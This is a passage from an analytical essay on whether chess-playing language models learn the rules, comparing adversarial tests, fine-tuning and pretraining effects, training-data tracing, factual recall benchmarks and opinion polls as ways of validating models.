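A rate of 39 per cent might seem fairly good against an opponent with access to the model's probabilities. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the Lichess model did well because its games kept returning to familiar kinds of position. A model of human games predicts sensible moves, which tend to lead to positions like those in its training data. They therefore replaced the familiar openings with random legal moves. The table shows how often each opponent succeeded against this model.

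| How the opponent chooses its moves | Familiar opening | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks an illegal reply | 39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| At random | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Plays the move the model expects least | 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |
| Seeks errors in the board probe | 6% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 24.5% |

Even an opponent that moved at random succeeded in half of the trials after the longest openings. The model's score on recorded games is therefore a poor guide to how it does on legal games in general. The third opponent uses the same idea as the adversarial detours in Manhattan. It did worse than the random opponent every time, so a model that handles such detours may still be easy to beat.

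The random openings in this comparison are longer as well as less familiar, and their length might make them harder for the model even if people had played them. A test with familiar openings of 20, 40 and 60 moves would separate the two effects.

The results also make it less clear that synthetic games are better for training, as they clearly seemed to be in Othello. In chess, the model that learned next-token prediction from 10 million random games failed in 97 per cent of trials against the strongest opponent, even with openings from its own training data. The Lichess model failed less often than that even after 60 random moves. Random games cover more of what the rules allow, but apparently 10 million of them were not enough.

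### How serious the failures are

People make illegal moves too, especially in strange positions or when they are short of time. These models have a harder task than a player at a board, since they receive only the list of moves. A person who heard 60 random moves and had to reply without seeing the board would probably make mistakes, and nobody would conclude that this person didn't know how a bishop moves. Balogh and Jelasity did not test people on the same task, so this comparison is informal.

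Soundness is also all-or-nothing. A model that failed in one position out of trillions would be unsound, although most people would say it knew the rules. The failure rates are therefore more informative than the verdict that every model is unsound. These rates depend on how hard the opponent tries to make the model fail, and no ordinary player could search the model's probabilities for weak points.

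Some of the failures may not be violations of the rules. The models mark the end of a game with a special token, and Balogh and Jelasity count this token as an error if the game could continue. But about 70 per cent of the Lichess games in the training data ended early, for example because a player resigned. Resigning is legal, so a model that ends a hopeless game may be imitating people.

This matters most with a harmless opponent that plays the moves the model prefers, with any illegal ones corrected. The Lichess model ended the game wrongly in 21 per cent of trials against this opponent and made an illegal move in only 3 per cent. Illegal moves were the main cause of failure in most other cases, and the strongest attack on the Lichess model is not among the listed exceptions.

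Other failures come from the length of the game. No training game had more than 150 moves, and many models suddenly became very unreliable beyond that point. This was most common in models trained on a large collection to spread their probability over all legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models have no abstract representation of the board. A simpler explanation is that GPT-2 has separate parameters for each place in a sequence, and training never adjusted those for places beyond the longest game. The taxi model has the same limitation after 99 moves. A model could therefore know the rules and still fail in games longer than those it was trained on.

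More training data helped. Among models trained on random games with next-token prediction, an opponent that moved at random succeeded in 95 per cent of trials against the model trained on 500,000 games, 85 per cent with 2 million games and 67 per cent with 10 million. The strongest opponent still succeeded almost every time, but its trials lasted longer, averaging 21 moves against the 500,000-game model and 52 against the 10-million-game model. This is what one would expect if the models were gradually learning the rules, with gaps that become rarer and harder to find.

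The kinds of error varied with the model's training and its opponent. Models trained on random games struggled most with king moves, while those trained on next-token prediction with large collections of human or engine games struggled most with pawn moves. Against the strongest opponent, models made more errors involving the rules themselves, such as choosing a piece that can't move. Against weaker opponents, they more often tried to move from an empty square or move one of the opponent's pieces, which shows that they had lost track of the board.

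### Using the rules internally

An unsound model may still use an internal board, just as the random-walk taxi model used its map even though it sometimes got lost. Reliable moves also don't establish that a model has such a board, so Karvonen's edits are better evidence of one.

Balogh and Jelasity tested the same question from outside the model, using the opponent that plays whichever legal move makes the board probe least accurate. If the model relied on the board state the probe decodes to choose its moves, it should make more illegal moves when the probe is less accurate.

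As designed, the opponent caused the probe to make far more errors than in ordinary games. But after familiar openings, the Lichess model failed in only 6 per cent of trials, fewer than with random moves. Only 19 per cent of its illegal moves were legal on the probe's mistaken board, so most did not follow from the mistakes the probe had revealed.

This is good evidence that this probe doesn't show what the model relies on. But like the researchers' comparison of gradients, it concerns only the last layer. An opponent that targeted a probe on a middle layer might be more successful.

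It also helps to separate tracking the board from applying the rules. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) describes a 270-million-parameter model that receives the position itself instead of the list of moves. It learned to predict Stockfish's preferred move in more than 500 million positions. The researchers excluded every position that could arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens, from the training data and then tested the model on such positions.

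On 2,000 positions of the familiar kind, all the model's moves were legal. The share of legal moves was 97.2 per cent with extra pieces and 96.5 per cent for starting positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. In an extreme test with up to 15 white knights, it was still 90.2 per cent. The model is not sound, and nobody searched for its weakest positions as Balogh and Jelasity did. But it had clearly learned something about how pieces move that applied well beyond its training data.

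A model that receives only moves has to work out the position first, which may be much of the difficulty. That would fit the trouble Walker and Lyons's models had with long random games and the taxi model's tendency to get lost. These are different models and tasks, so the parallel is only suggestive.

Giving a model the board does not remove every error. On 1,000 unfamiliar chess puzzles, the model that Mészáros and colleagues trained made four illegal moves, each time moving a piece that was shielding its own king from attack. Such a piece was present in 342 positions, so the model usually followed the rule against exposing the king. Toshniwal's models were also slow to learn this rule.

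## What fine-tuning contributes

The model in the 2020 study could have learned chess from two sources. The web pages used to train GPT-2 probably included some writing about chess, and the fine-tuning text was almost entirely about it. When the model moves a bishop correctly, we can't tell which source it learned this from by checking the move against the rules. This matters when crediting fine-tuning with making the check possible, or when treating a passed check as evidence about the base model.

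### What comes from fine-tuning and what comes from chess

Fine-tuning gave Feldman and Bucchiarone three advantages. They knew the text they had added, so they could compare the model's output with it. The text was about one narrow topic, so eight prompts covered much of it. Because a program had generated the sentences from templates, another program could parse the model's imitations of them.

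Researchers could call some of the model's moves illegal because chess has rules, not because the model was fine-tuned. A model fine-tuned on restaurant reviews could have all three advantages, but there would be no rules to check its output against. A program can check chess moves from any model, however it was trained, as long as the program can read the moves.

Knowing the fine-tuning text is also less of an advantage than it seems, because a fine-tuned model starts from the base model's parameters and so still depends on millions of web pages that the researchers have not examined. If the model writes something that isn't in the chess descriptions, they can't easily tell whether it came from those pages. A model trained from scratch on the descriptions would have no other source, so it would suit Feldman and Bucchiarone's argument better.

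### The missing comparison

To separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, researchers would need to give the same test to three models: the base model, the fine-tuned model, and a model with the same architecture trained from scratch on the same chess text. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model shows what the chess text added, and comparing it with the model trained from scratch shows what pretraining added.

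| Base model | Fine-tuned model | Trained from scratch | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Passes | The chess text is enough |
| Fails | Passes | Fails | The model needs both pretraining and the chess text |
| Passes | Passes | Fails | Pretraining is enough |
| Passes | Passes | Passes | Either source is enough |

The 2020 study tested only fine-tuned models, but it varied the amount of chess text, which provides some indirect evidence of what fine-tuning contributes. The table shows the share of illegal moves for three pieces.

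| Lines of chess text | Bishop | Knight | Rook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 63.13% | 29.01% | 0.06% |
| 100,000 | 34.91% | 17.10% | 0.08% |
| 200,000 | 8.86% | 2.30% | 0.04% |
| 400,000 | 0.47% | 0.16% | 0.07% |
| Full set | 0.35% | 0.15% | 0.13% |

GPT-2 probably learned how bishops move from the chess text, because its error rate kept falling as the researchers added games beyond the first 50,000 lines (about 1,400 games). If it had already learned the move from the web, those lines should have been plenty to teach it the new sentence format. The rook result is harder to interpret. GPT-2 might have already known how rooks move, or it might have quickly picked up the simple pattern in the names of the rook's squares. Training a model from scratch on the same 50,000 lines would help to decide between these explanations.

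Testing the base model takes more care because the original GPT-2 would rarely continue a prompt such as "In move 20" with a chess move. A program would then usually have no move to check for legality. A fairer test would include sample sentences in the prompt, or compare the probabilities the model gives to different squares after "White moves bishop from f1 to".

### Chess models before and after fine-tuning

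The early study *The Chess Transformer* has the same gap, because it tested neither the base model nor one trained from scratch. Noever, Ciolino and Kalin fine-tuned a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on 2.8 million games in PGN. They report that the higher-rated player won 70.9 per cent of the generated games, which suggests that the model had linked ratings to results. However, they give no figure for the real games, so it's unclear how closely the generated games match them.

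Their error rates are also hard to reconcile. They report that about 10 per cent of moves were illegal, but that only 2 to 8 per cent of generated games failed. The generated games averaged 67 moves, so if each move had a 10 per cent chance of being illegal, fewer than one game in 1,000 would have been free of errors. The 10 per cent figure may come from live play against people, where a program filtered out the illegal moves.

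In *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data*, Fauber (2024) tested ten general base models with 28 million to 8 billion parameters. Each model received 1,000 chess positions, written as lists of squares and pieces such as "h1:K, a2:P", and had to give White's next move. All ten, including the smallest GPT-2, scored 0 per cent for legal moves.

These scores are suspiciously low for a test of chess knowledge, because a model that always gave the same common move would sometimes be right by luck. The models probably failed to answer with a readable move. The board format was unusual, and eight of the ten models had not been specifically trained to follow instructions. Their scores may therefore reflect the format more than what they had learned about chess.

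Fauber then fine-tuned two of the models, with 28 million and 125 million parameters, on between 1,000 and 1,000,000 examples. With a million examples, the larger model nearly always proposed a legal move in ordinary positions. But the 10 million examples in the dataset included only about 80,000 different combinations of position and move, so each occurred 125 times on average. A random million would contain most of the test positions, so the model could have memorized many of the answers.

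A harder test used 1,000 chess problems in which White could give check or checkmate in one move. The share of the 125-million-parameter model's moves that were legal rose from 16 per cent after 1,000 training examples to 33, 52 and then 60 per cent after a million. This is much less impressive than the result for ordinary positions, but it's better evidence that the chess examples taught the model something general. The study has no model trained from scratch, so it can't show whether pretraining helped.

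Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) used far more data in *Complete Chess Games Enable LLM Become A Chess Master*. They fine-tuned a general model with 3 billion parameters on positions paired with Stockfish's top move, so the standard was engine play instead of human play. After training on half a billion tokens, the model, ChessLLM, made legal moves in 99.11 per cent of 10,000 positions outside its training data. In full games against Stockfish, over 90 per cent of its moves were legal.

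ChessLLM has a reported Elo rating of 1788, with up to ten attempts at each move to find a legal one. This looks too high. The rating comes from 100 games against a version of Stockfish rated in the paper at 1570 to 1720, of which ChessLLM won 30, drew 1 and lost 69. By the standard Elo formula, a score of 30.5 per cent puts a player about 143 points below the opponent, which would give ChessLLM a rating of roughly 1430 to 1580. Its results against two weaker versions of Stockfish suggest a similar level.

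### With and without pretraining

Jiang's *Building a Natural Language Chess Engine with Pretraining and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a student project at Stanford, came close to making the missing comparison. Jiang trained six versions of the largest GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) on questions and answers about chess positions, three starting from the pretrained parameters and three from scratch. When asked to evaluate positions, the pretrained versions gave a readable number every time, while the others did so in 8 to 52 per cent of their answers.

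One model of each kind then chose moves in 100 positions by evaluating the result of every legal move. Each matched Stockfish's choice 4 times, compared with an average of 3.8 for random moves. Pretraining had helped the model write proper answers but had not improved its chess. However, training was short, covering at most about a tenth of the examples, and neither model had learned to choose moves. The project therefore provides little evidence about how much pretraining helps a model that does learn.

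Yuan and Søgaard (2025) make a fuller comparison for Othello in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on the same games, with and without pretraining on language. The table shows how often the models' next move was illegal after training on championship games.

| Model | 2,000 games, from scratch | 2,000 games, pretrained | All games, from scratch | All games, pretrained |
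|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 49.8% | 52.6% | 5.6% | 13.6% |
| BART | 25.2% | 54.0% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| T5 | 20.9% | 45.5% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Flan-T5 | 23.4% | 31.7% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| LLaMA-2 | 27.8% | 43.1% | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Mistral | 22.1% | 16.8% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 25.2% | 20.9% | 5.5% | 6.0% |

Pretraining hurt more often than it helped, and it more than doubled GPT-2's error rate on the full set. Yuan and Søgaard suggest that knowledge of language may interfere with learning the structure of the game. The differences could also come from the training settings, since they used the same defaults throughout and these may have suited some models better than others. With the largest set of synthetic games, every model's error rate was below 0.1 per cent, whether or not it had been pretrained. A model can evidently learn the rules from enough games without pretraining on web text,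 as Toshniwal's chess models also show.

The result may not carry over fully to the 2020 study. The Othello models received moves as tokens from a new vocabulary of 60 squares, so their knowledge of particular words helped little. Feldman and Bucchiarone's model read English sentences, and GPT-2 had already seen words such as "bishop" and "moves". Some researchers expect pretraining to help even without familiar words. Zhang and colleagues (a different team from ChessLLM's) built Allie from GPT-2's parameters. They admit that this approach "may seem surprising" for a task without language, and cite its success in other fields.

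### How close a model is to passing

A model can fail a test and still have learned most of what it needs to pass. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) shows this with chess models trained from scratch. The models read whole games but were not trained to predict replies to check. When its king was in check, a model with 64 million parameters gave 48 per cent of its probability to moves that were illegal only because of the check, compared with 2 per cent for a fully trained model.

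The first model was still good at choosing among the legal replies. When there were at least two, the one it ranked highest was the move played in the game 64 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the fully trained model and 30 per cent by chance. Its other training had taught it which replies people prefer, but not that it had to get out of check.

Marosi and Antal then restored the missing training. From the best starting points, their models reached a set level of legal replies with less than 1 per cent of the tokens that an untrained model needed, or 3.1 to 7.5 per cent including a short preparatory run. As a control, they taught the models an artificial rule by consistently swapping the labels of the correct moves. An untrained model learned the real and artificial rules about equally fast. The partly trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the artificial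 one, so their earlier training had prepared them specifically for the real rule.

These models had already learned chess from other positions, which is much better preparation than general web pages. But the same method could show what GPT-2's pretraining contributed to the 2020 experiment. Researchers could fine-tune GPT-2 on the original descriptions and, separately, on a copy that swaps the words "rook" and "bishop". The two texts should be almost equally easy for an untrained model to learn. If GPT-2 needed more of the altered text to do equally well, it must have learned something about these pieces from the web.

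### When the base model knows too little

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, argue that a lack of chess in pretraining limits what later training can achieve. They trained three general models with 3 to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. A chess network scored each move by estimating the chance of winning. After training on 19,200 puzzle positions, the models solved at most 25 to 30 per cent of new puzzles, well below the 60 to 80 per cent that the researchers expect of human experts.

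The models learned nothing useful unless the prompt listed the legal moves. They also learned much better with standard notation than with UCI, perhaps because standard notation is more common on the web. An extra round of training on 1,000 worked solutions from OpenAI's o3 model did not raise their peak performance. The original models, including the versions trained to follow instructions, all scored 0.0 per cent when asked to write out the position that resulted from one to five given moves.

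The models may plausibly lack chess knowledge, but part of the evidence again mixes chess ability with the ability to follow a format. In another test, the models had to choose the better of two moves. One scored only 12.7 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Its instruction-following version scored 52.4 per cent. ChessLLM also started from a general model of similar size, and it learned to make legal moves after training on much more chess. The ceiling that Hwang and colleagues found may therefore apply to reinforcement learning on a small set of puzzles, not to further training in general. For the chess models in *ChessArena*, the developers tried to supply the missing knowledge by fine-tuning general models on conversations about chess and then on games before starting reinforcement learning.

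### QUEEN and the limits of exact checks

In October 2026, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen at Princeton presented QUEEN in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. QUEEN joins a general language model with 3 billion parameters to a network from the chess engine Leela, which supplies the chess knowledge. The Leela network processes the position, and connecting layers pass its activations to the language model, which writes the recommended move and an explanation.

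In the first stage of training, the researchers left both networks unchanged and trained only the connecting layers and new tokens for squares and pieces. The training text consisted of questions about the board, with answers that a program had generated and verified. On new questions, the accuracy was:

- 99.97 per cent on where the pieces stand now
- 99.97 per cent on where they will stand after up to eight given moves
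- 98.97 per cent on the moves, captures and checks available now
- 96.07 per cent on those available after the given moves.

They next trained QUEEN on explanations by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, then for seven rounds on its own improved explanations. In each round, QUEEN analysed the positions after its candidate moves, another language model combined these analyses, and Stockfish helped filter out bad ones. QUEEN's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the Lichess rating of a typical grandmaster. Each estimate rests on 32 games, so the margin of error is probably at least 100 points. That could explain why the rating fell from 2539 to 2434 in one round.

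Unlike the 2020 study, this one tested what the parts of the system contribute. Before the seven rounds, QUEEN's first move avoided a serious mistake in 73.9 per cent of 1,000 puzzles. This fell to 9.7 per cent when the researchers replaced the Leela network with a written list of the pieces, and to 1.3 per cent when they kept Leela but left out the board questions. The language model's pretraining was not enough for good chess, and neither was access to Leela without training in how to use it.

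Programs can check whether QUEEN's moves are legal and use Stockfish to judge their quality. The final version avoided a serious mistake on the first move in 91.6 per cent of the puzzles, and throughout its predicted sequence of moves in 68.8 per cent. QUEEN's explanations are harder to check. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-5.6-Sol gave them an average of 4.45 for fluency but only 2.76 for the accuracy of their chess concepts. GPT-5.6-Sol had access to Stockfish's preferred moves, but still had to assess whether each description fitted the position. It had also written QUEEN's first training explanations, and it gave its own explanations the highest score for concepts, 3.61. That score may be deserved, but scores from strong human players would be more convincing.

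One of QUEEN's published explanations says that a black knight on f8 is "still on its starting square". Black's knights start on b8 and g8, so a program could catch this error. The explanation also says that Black has the "bishop pair", which normally means an advantage over an opponent who has lost a bishop. White still has both bishops, so the statement is literally true but misleading, and a simple check of the pieces would pass it. The knight error is more worrying in one respect, because QUEEN answers direct questions about the board almost perfectly, but this accuracy evidently doesn't always carry over to its prose.

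### What a pass says about the base model

If a fine-tuned model passes a chess check, its base model was at least a workable starting point for learning chess from that text. But the base model didn't necessarily know any chess beforehand, since a model with random parameters may learn the same thing. A failure after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the base model knew nothing, because, as Fauber acknowledges, repeated fine-tuning can erase part of what a model learned in pretraining.

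Passing the chess check is even weaker evidence about other subjects. Feldman and Bucchiarone found the association between prisoners and torture in a larger GPT-2 than the one they fine-tuned on chess. Because the chess results concern a different model and subject, they give no reason to believe that the association matches what people wrote on the web.

The effects of further training can be narrow even within chess. Marosi and Antal took a small model trained on games without checks and trained it on 3,072 replies to knight checks. The probability it gave to legal replies to knight checks rose from 57 to 90 per cent. But a player can't block a knight's check, so none of these replies was a block. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability the model gave to legal replies fell from 39 to 35 per cent. A test that used only knight checks would have shown the large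 improvement but not the decline.

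## Why general web-trained models lack such a check

Feldman and Bucchiarone never set out in one place why nobody can validate a general web-trained model, but their remarks add up to an argument with three premises:

1. The training text is too large to examine.
2. Much of what people write online about human activity has no established fact behind it.
3. No rule book states which associations are permitted. They don't say this outright, but it is why they turned to games, whose rules limit what a player may do.

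The conclusion that there is nothing to compare the model with rests on premises about two different comparisons. The size of the training text matters for checking whether the model reproduces that text, and the lack of established facts matters for checking whether its statements are true.

### Three targets

A model's associations can be faithful to its training text, to the people who wrote that text, or to the world. The table shows what each of these means for chess and for the prompt "The prisoner was", which GPT-2 continued with torture about 40 to 50 per cent of the time.

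| Target | "The prisoner was" | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | How often the training pages continue these words with torture | The moves in the game descriptions |
| People who wrote it | How common the writers believe torture of prisoners to be | The moves the players chose |
| The world | How common it is | The rules of chess |

To check the first target, a researcher would collect the passages in GPT-2's training pages that contain the prompt and calculate what share of them go on to mention torture. That share would not show what the writers believe, because people don't write about prisoners in proportion to what they believe about them. A journalist may report a case of torture because it is unusual, and a novelist may invent one. To check the second target, the researcher would have to ask the writers. To check the third, the researcher would need evidence from prisons, such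 as inspections and interviews with former prisoners, and would have to decide which countries, years and acts to count.

The three answers could be far apart. Suppose that 45 per cent of the passages involve torture, that the writers believe on average that 10 per cent of prisoners are tortured, and that the true figure is 2 per cent. (These numbers are invented.) A model that mentions torture 45 per cent of the time would match its training text, but its rate would be far higher than both the writers' estimate and the true figure. Feldman and Bucchiarone want to learn about beliefs, but they infer a link in online writing from GPT-2's answers.

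In chess, copying what people did and following the rules are nearly the same target, because the players in the game records kept to the rules. Feldman and Bucchiarone used their legality program to check the human games for illegal moves, in case transcription errors had taught the model any, and found none. Unlike a belief everyone shares about prisons, a belief all players share about how a knight moves can't be mistaken, because the rules of chess are whatever players have agreed on.

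This makes chess convenient for testing a model, but it also means that a low rate of illegal moves can't show which target the model is faithful to.

### Searching the training text

The first premise was already too strong in 2020. GPT-2's training text fits on a laptop, and a simple program can search it for a phrase. A random sample of 1,000 matching passages would give the share involving torture to within about 3 percentage points. OpenAI did not release the text, but Feldman and Bucchiarone's own paper refers to an open-source version. The text's size is an obstacle only to checking every association, since nobody could list them all.

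Researchers can now search much larger collections. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches all the training data of OLMo, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. For one of these models, the data come to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The system's index lists every position in the data, sorted by the text that starts there, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary. The program can find them without reading everything else.

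OLMoTrace finds the longest passages of a model's response that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps those with the least common wording and retrieves up to ten documents for each, which takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response. For example, when OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the system found the same words in OLMo's training documents. Liu and colleagues warn that a match is not evidence for the statement and doesn't show that the document caused the model to write it.

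The system can also miss a source that uses different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on computer code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on passages of 7 tokens but much worse on passages longer than 15 tokens, because each new name interrupted the match. An association between prison and torture could come from thousands of passages that share no long phrase, so tracing a single response is a poor way to measure that association.

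Counting is more suitable. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared models' probabilities with the frequencies in their training text:

frequency of a next token = (times the context occurs followed by that token) / (times the context occurs)

If "The prisoner was" occurred 10,000 times in the training text and "released" came next in 800 of those cases, a model that matched the text's frequencies exactly would give "released" a probability of 8 per cent.

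Izzo tested the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on a public collection called the Pile. The match was almost perfect for 20 per cent of the sampled contexts, with a total variation distance of at most 0.56 percentage points. These were mostly templates and computer code with only one likely continuation. The sample deliberately included many short and many frequent contexts, so the share in ordinary text would be different.

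Many of the worst matches were for contexts that occurred only once or twice, where the observed frequency is unreliable. More surprisingly, the models also did badly on some contexts that occurred at least 10,000 times. Among frequent contexts, the 12-billion-parameter model's error rose with the variety of continuations, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Longer contexts reduced the problem. "The prisoner was" is short and allows many continuations, so a model's probabilities for it may be well off even if it is common in the training text.

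Somebody would therefore have to count the cases in GPT-2's training text before treating its torture figure of 40 to 50 per cent as a measurement of that text. The figure could still be right, because Izzo compared one token at a time, and a model could give the wrong probabilities to "beaten" and "tortured" while getting their total right.

Counting how often things are mentioned in the training data can also help to show whether a model's judgments follow the text or the world. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, works of art and products in the 7.4 trillion training tokens of two newer OLMo models. They then asked the models which of two names was more popular. The larger model's judgments had an average rank correlation of 0.795 with the counts and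 0.755 with Wikipedia page views, the researchers' measure of real popularity. For the 200 least-mentioned names of each type, the correlations were 0.31 and 0.10.

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow the training text more closely than real popularity. This is plausible, but they report only correlations with the counts. To support the conclusion, they would also need to compare the judgments directly with the page views. The low correlations for obscure names suggest that the text is a poor guide to those names' popularity, although the narrower range of counts probably lowers both figures.

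The same approach works for associations that have no right answer. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) examines the foods and clothes that an OLMo model links with 110 cultures. The model tended to have memorized more items for cultures mentioned in more training documents, with rank correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing.

### Text from outside the web

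A current model learns some of its associations from web pages and others from later training on example conversations and on people's or other models' preferences between answers. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that the phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile and occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a collection used to train OLMo. In a set of instruction examples used for later training, the phrase occurs roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion.

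Even a small amount of later training text can matter. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to find training documents that matched a model's answers to moral questions. For answers in English, 96.4 per cent of the matching documents came from pretraining and only 2.8 per cent from the last stages of training, which a search of the web text alone would have missed. But by Liu and colleagues' figures, those stages supplied only about 0.05 per cent of all the documents, so their documents turned up about 50 times as often as their share would suggest.

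### Secrecy

All these studies used open models. *Olmo 3* (2025) presents a family of models whose developers released the data from every stage of training, but most leading developers don't do this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the criteria and the list of companies had also changed. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

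European Union law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began in August 2026. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a web page from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, lists 80 such summaries and 46 models that appear to lack a required one, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab gave the summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. It gave the summary for Apertus, an open Swiss model, an A and an A+.

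AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most developers say they used Common Crawl, a regularly updated archive of web pages, but not which version. None of those assessed by early August had named the specific websites it crawled. Outsiders therefore can't use the summaries to reconstruct the text, let alone count phrases in it. For the leading models, the obstacle is secrecy more than size, and the companies themselves could do the counting.

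### Questions with known answers

The second premise is true of much online writing, but people can still ask a general model about settled matters. Feldman and Bucchiarone cite an early example, *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), in which Petroni and colleagues turned known facts into sentences with a word missing, such as "Dante was born in ___." The model ranks the possible words for the blank, and its score is better the higher it ranks the right one. The test doesn't require fine-tuning the model or looking at its training text.

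Scores were low at first. According to *CoLAKE* (2020), Google's BERT ranked the right word first for 32.5 per cent of the facts in one large set, and for 23.3 per cent after researchers removed the facts that were easy to guess. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) points out that such scores are a lower bound, since a model may fail with one wording and succeed with another. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that recall is still a problem for GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts in its test but often failed to recall them when asked. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

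More recent tests include *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025). One part of the FACTS test consists of questions about single facts, with short answers that Wikipedia must support. The answers are easy to mark, but the questions cover only facts that are in Wikipedia and that somebody thought to ask about.

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, let the model choose the subjects instead. They had GPT-5-mini write an encyclopedia from memory. It started with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote about the subjects each article linked to, until it had about a million articles. Another language model then compared a sample of the claims with Wikipedia and selected websites. For a random sample of subjects, the evidence supported 68.4 per cent of the claims, contradicted 1.2 per cent, and was insufficient to judge the other 30.5 per cent.

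The model was nearly always right where there was evidence to check its claims against. But the share of claims that nobody could check rose from 4 per cent for subjects one link away from the starting article to 43 per cent for those six links away. Saeed and Razniewski describe the main failure as silence rather than error, but they acknowledge that the unsettled claims could be obscure facts or plausible inventions. Feldman and Bucchiarone's second premise holds for these claims.

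A factual check can also miss the associations that interested Feldman and Bucchiarone, because articles can be about equally accurate and still associate the same events with different ideas. Saeed and Razniewski had models write about Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia from different political viewpoints. The left-leaning articles used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" more often, while the conservative ones had more about development. But the share of checkable claims that were correct differed by at most 3.6 percentage points.

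### Comparing models with people

The third premise is correct, but its effect is limited. A single continuation of "The prisoner was" can't be wrong on its own, as an illegal chess move can, because both "released" and "tortured" are possible. Only the proportions can be wrong, so a check has to compare the model's frequencies with a record, as a chess check can do with the record of human play. For opinions, polls can supply such a record.

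In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a test called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. They measured the probability that each of nine language models gave to each answer, then compared these probabilities with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

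Their score takes account of the order of the answers. It uses the smallest amount of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions equal, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. For a question with N ordered answers:

score = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

Suppose everybody chooses the first of four answers, "A great deal". A model that always chooses the second, "A fair amount", is one step away and scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A model that always chooses the last, "Not at all", is three steps away and scores 0. Total variation distance would be the same for both models.

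Averaged over all topics, the models agreed with the US public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. OpenAI's base model davinci scored between 0.77 and 0.79 for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The later text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained with human feedback, scored 0.72 for liberals and 0.66 for the very conservative. It often gave nearly all its probability to one answer; for example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 per cent. In this case, the model with further training was less faithful, which complicates a claim that links validation to fine-tuning.

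These models are long out of date, but the method doesn't depend on them. Santurkar and colleagues also found that a model's leanings varied by topic, with generally liberal models giving conservative answers about religion. A good match on one topic is therefore weak evidence of a good match on another. The polls also describe American adults, a different population from the people who wrote a model's training text.

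Researchers can test associations in a similar way. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), a study of attitudes to a Dutch street language, compared language models' ratings of 80 names for ethnic background, gender, age and social class with people's ratings. Agreement was generally best for gender. On ethnic background, the ratings from one model, GEITje-7B-ultra, had a correlation of −0.71 with people's ratings, and the researchers excluded it from the main experiments. This check validated general models against people on one narrow question, and it was strict enough for a model to fail.

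### General models at chess

If chess provides such good ground truth, the simplest reply to Feldman and Bucchiarone is to test a general model on chess. Bhaskar and colleagues tested three general models, without fine-tuning them, as a comparison for QUEEN, their own chess model. In the table, a mistake is a move that lowers the expected win rate by at least 10 percentage points compared with Stockfish's choice.

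| Model | Estimated rating | First move not a mistake, positions from human games | First move not a mistake, puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 | 89.0% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 86.8% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 73.6% | 53.5% |

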